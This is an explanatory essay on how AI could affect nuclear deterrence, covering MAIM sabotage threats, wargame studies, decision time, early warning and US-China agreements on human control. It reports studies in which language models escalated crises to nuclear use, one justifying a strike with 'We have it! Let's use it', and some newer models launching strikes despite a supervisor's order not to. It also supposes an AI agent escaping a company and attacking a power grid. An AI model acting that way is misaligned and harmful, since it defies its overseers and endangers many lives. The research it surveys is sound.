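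Uncertainty can also restrain leaders. According to the essay, AI will help states hide weapons as well as find them, for example by inserting fake images into a satellite feed. A general who can't trust the images is less likely to promise the president a 99 percent chance that an attack would succeed.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think rival states could prevent a race to superintelligence by threatening each other's AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, and believe something like it is already the default situation. Any state that made a bid for AI dominance would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals could begin with cyberattacks that spoil the training of a new model and, if those failed, bomb data centres or the power plants that supply them.

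Unlike nuclear retaliation, which follows an attack that everyone can see, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on a state attacking first, based on its own judgement of a rival's AI research.

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney takes the United States as the leader and China as the rival, and reduces the argument to three claims: China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, it would respond with sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months, and the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. He puts the chances at about 70, 60 and 60 percent, each assuming that the previous claims hold, so the chance that all three hold is about 25 percent. These are one researcher's guesses. Lowering each by ten percentage points would reduce the combined chance to 15 percent, and raising each by ten would increase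 it to 39 percent.

China might not notice the danger in time. Delaney thinks Chinese intelligence could follow American projects fairly closely, since AI companies are poorly protected against espionage and progress has been steady. But a sudden breakthrough could take China by surprise. Influential people in China are also more sceptical than their American counterparts that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence, so they might draw the wrong conclusion from the data.

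Even if China is watching closely, it has no obvious moment to act, because the United States could add computing power gradually without ever giving China a clear reason to attack. Delaney replies that deterrence can work without an exact limit. Russia doesn't know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO countries would never shoot one down. China could also use small acts of sabotage to show where its limits were before trying anything worse.

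Gradual escalation still depends on both governments being able to control it. Data centres are part of the economy and increasingly of the armed forces, so the United States might see an attack on them as the start of a wider war. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, applies Schelling's image of two enemies standing in a room full of gasoline, each holding matches. Neither would start a fire deliberately, but every threatening move makes one more likely.

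Sabotage might also fail if the United States put data centres underground or spread the training of a model across many sites. Delaney answers that most computing power is still concentrated in a few places, and that moving it would give China time to catch up. He notes that supporters of MAIM might want data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and with less than the best possible security. Weaker security would make it easier for rivals to look inside and to launch cyberattacks instead of missiles, but it would also make the AI easier to steal.

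### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested how AI might behave in a crisis by having language models play national leaders. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues ran separate simulations with five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional countries for two simulated weeks. Each country could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks, invade or use nuclear weapons, and another model described the consequences.

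*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the results. All five models escalated, sometimes suddenly, though peaceful actions were more common than violent ones. Nuclear use was rare but occurred with most of the models. The most violent was a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, which justified one nuclear attack with "We have it! Let's use it". The models are now several generations out of date, but Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones in 2025 and found that some launched nuclear strikes even when a supervisor told them not to.

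Kenneth Payne, a strategist at King's College London, ran a more detailed experiment for *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, with two models leading rival nuclear powers in each. Every turn, a model assessed its opponent, predicted the opponent's next move, announced its own, and then chose an action that could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, and random accidents sometimes made an action more severe than the one the model had chosen.

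At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games. No model ever surrendered or fully gave in to its opponent's demands. All-out nuclear war was rare. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

The study found a 95 percent rate of nuclear use, but humans didn't play the same games, so nobody knows whether they would have used nuclear weapons less often. The scenarios started in severe crises and offered nuclear weapons as one step among many, which may have encouraged the models to use them. The models may also have detected that the games were simulations in which nobody would die. With so few games, the true rate for this setup could plausibly be anywhere between about 76 percent and nearly 100 percent, and a different setup could have a much lower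 one. The study is better evidence that details such as a deadline can change how cautiously a model acts than of how often an AI would start a nuclear war.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), an earlier study by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how national security experts and language models played the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. The two groups broadly agreed on strategy but differed significantly in the individual actions they chose. No government is known to let a language model decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so for now the more practical question is how AI advice might influence the person who decides.

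### Minutes to decide

Ronald Reagan complained in his memoirs that a president might have six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen. AI could leave a leader more of that time to decide by analysing the sensor data faster. But Kimball expects AI-driven warfare to shorten the time for human judgement, because each side will try to act first. He also worries that commanders will trust a list of options generated by an algorithm, because people under stress tend to believe machine output that sounds confident.

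People make poor decisions about nuclear war even without AI. In *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age* (2020), Paul Slovic, a psychologist who studies risk, and Herbert Lin, who works on security policy at Stanford, describe how people under pressure rely on fast, intuitive thinking. This works badly with large numbers, so the deaths of a million people don't feel a thousand times worse than the deaths of a thousand. People also tend to favor the value that is easiest to defend, which in a crisis is usually national security, even if they say they care just as much about foreign civilians. An AI recommendation that arrives in seconds leaves people little time for the slower thinking that could correct these errors.

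Rendall and colleagues accept that AI might be more rational than a frightened leader, but point out that it learns partly from human data and can miss things that people grasp intuitively. Petrov, for example, doubted a warning of an attack with only five missiles because of his general knowledge of how a war would start. An enemy could also feed the AI false information.

Weaker states may have stronger reasons to automate retaliation because they are more likely to fear losing their leaders in the first minutes of a war. The Modern War Institute essay reports that Russia still has its semi-automatic Perimeter system and that North Korea declared in 2022 that if an attack endangered its command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately". Some American analysts want the United States to build an AI-enabled system of this kind.

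### How AI could make nuclear war less likely

Better warning could prevent some of those mistakes. Suppose the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and a warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. About 99 percent of its alarms are then false. If AI reduced false alarms to one day in a million, half of all alarms would still be false, but false alarms would occur about once every 2,700 years instead of once every 27. Leaders who had never seen the system fail might then trust it too much.

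Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could also monitor compliance with arms control agreements and perhaps even let governments make commitments they couldn't later break. Nuclear agreements have worked partly because inspectors can measure physical things. Fujimoto and Benz give the example of two Soviet missiles that looked identical from the outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads.

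No equivalent test shows whether an AI model is dangerous. Monitoring the chips used to train it would be easier. Tan argues that such monitoring would calm the race in its early stages, when neither country is close to AGI. Near the end, it might intensify the race, because a country that saw its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe AI of its own.

Some defences make both sides safer. If AI fixes the security flaws in the networks that carry launch orders, or helps submarines stay hidden, retaliation becomes more certain and a first strike less attractive. The effect of missile defence is more ambiguous, since it also helps a country that strikes first.

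### What governments have agreed

France, Britain and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear use. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the narrower principle that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to the Modern War Institute essay, Lin has pointed out that governments seldom explain whether keeping a human "in the loop" also covers assessing early warnings. A president who personally ordered a launch because an AI had reported an attack would satisfy the 2024 agreement. Russia has been more ambiguous about human control than the United States or China.

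The United States and China set up an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence". War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) classes the arrangement as a confidence-building measure rather than arms control, because it includes no limits, verification or enforcement. Such measures can still prevent a misunderstanding. If an AI agent escaped from an American company and attacked a Chinese power grid, a quick call might persuade China that the American government hadn't ordered the attack.

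In November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US-China AI dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before their release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That would cover far more than nuclear weapons, but he didn't define "major" or "involved".

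The understanding doesn't appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) notes that China's state news agency reported only a general remark by Xi that the two countries should ensure AI "remains under human control".

At the summit with Putin the same day, Xi proposed a crisis-communication system for the three countries, according to Kang. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* reports that the leaders' declaration set no deadline or format for the promised talks on nuclear risks. Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, told the Associated Press that the meeting could at best start a process leading to sustained negotiations. In September he had called for a formal commitment to human control of nuclear use, regular reports on how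 each military uses AI in its nuclear operations, and automatic "firebreaks" to stop an AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. The nuclear powers have not agreed to a binding version of any of these measures.
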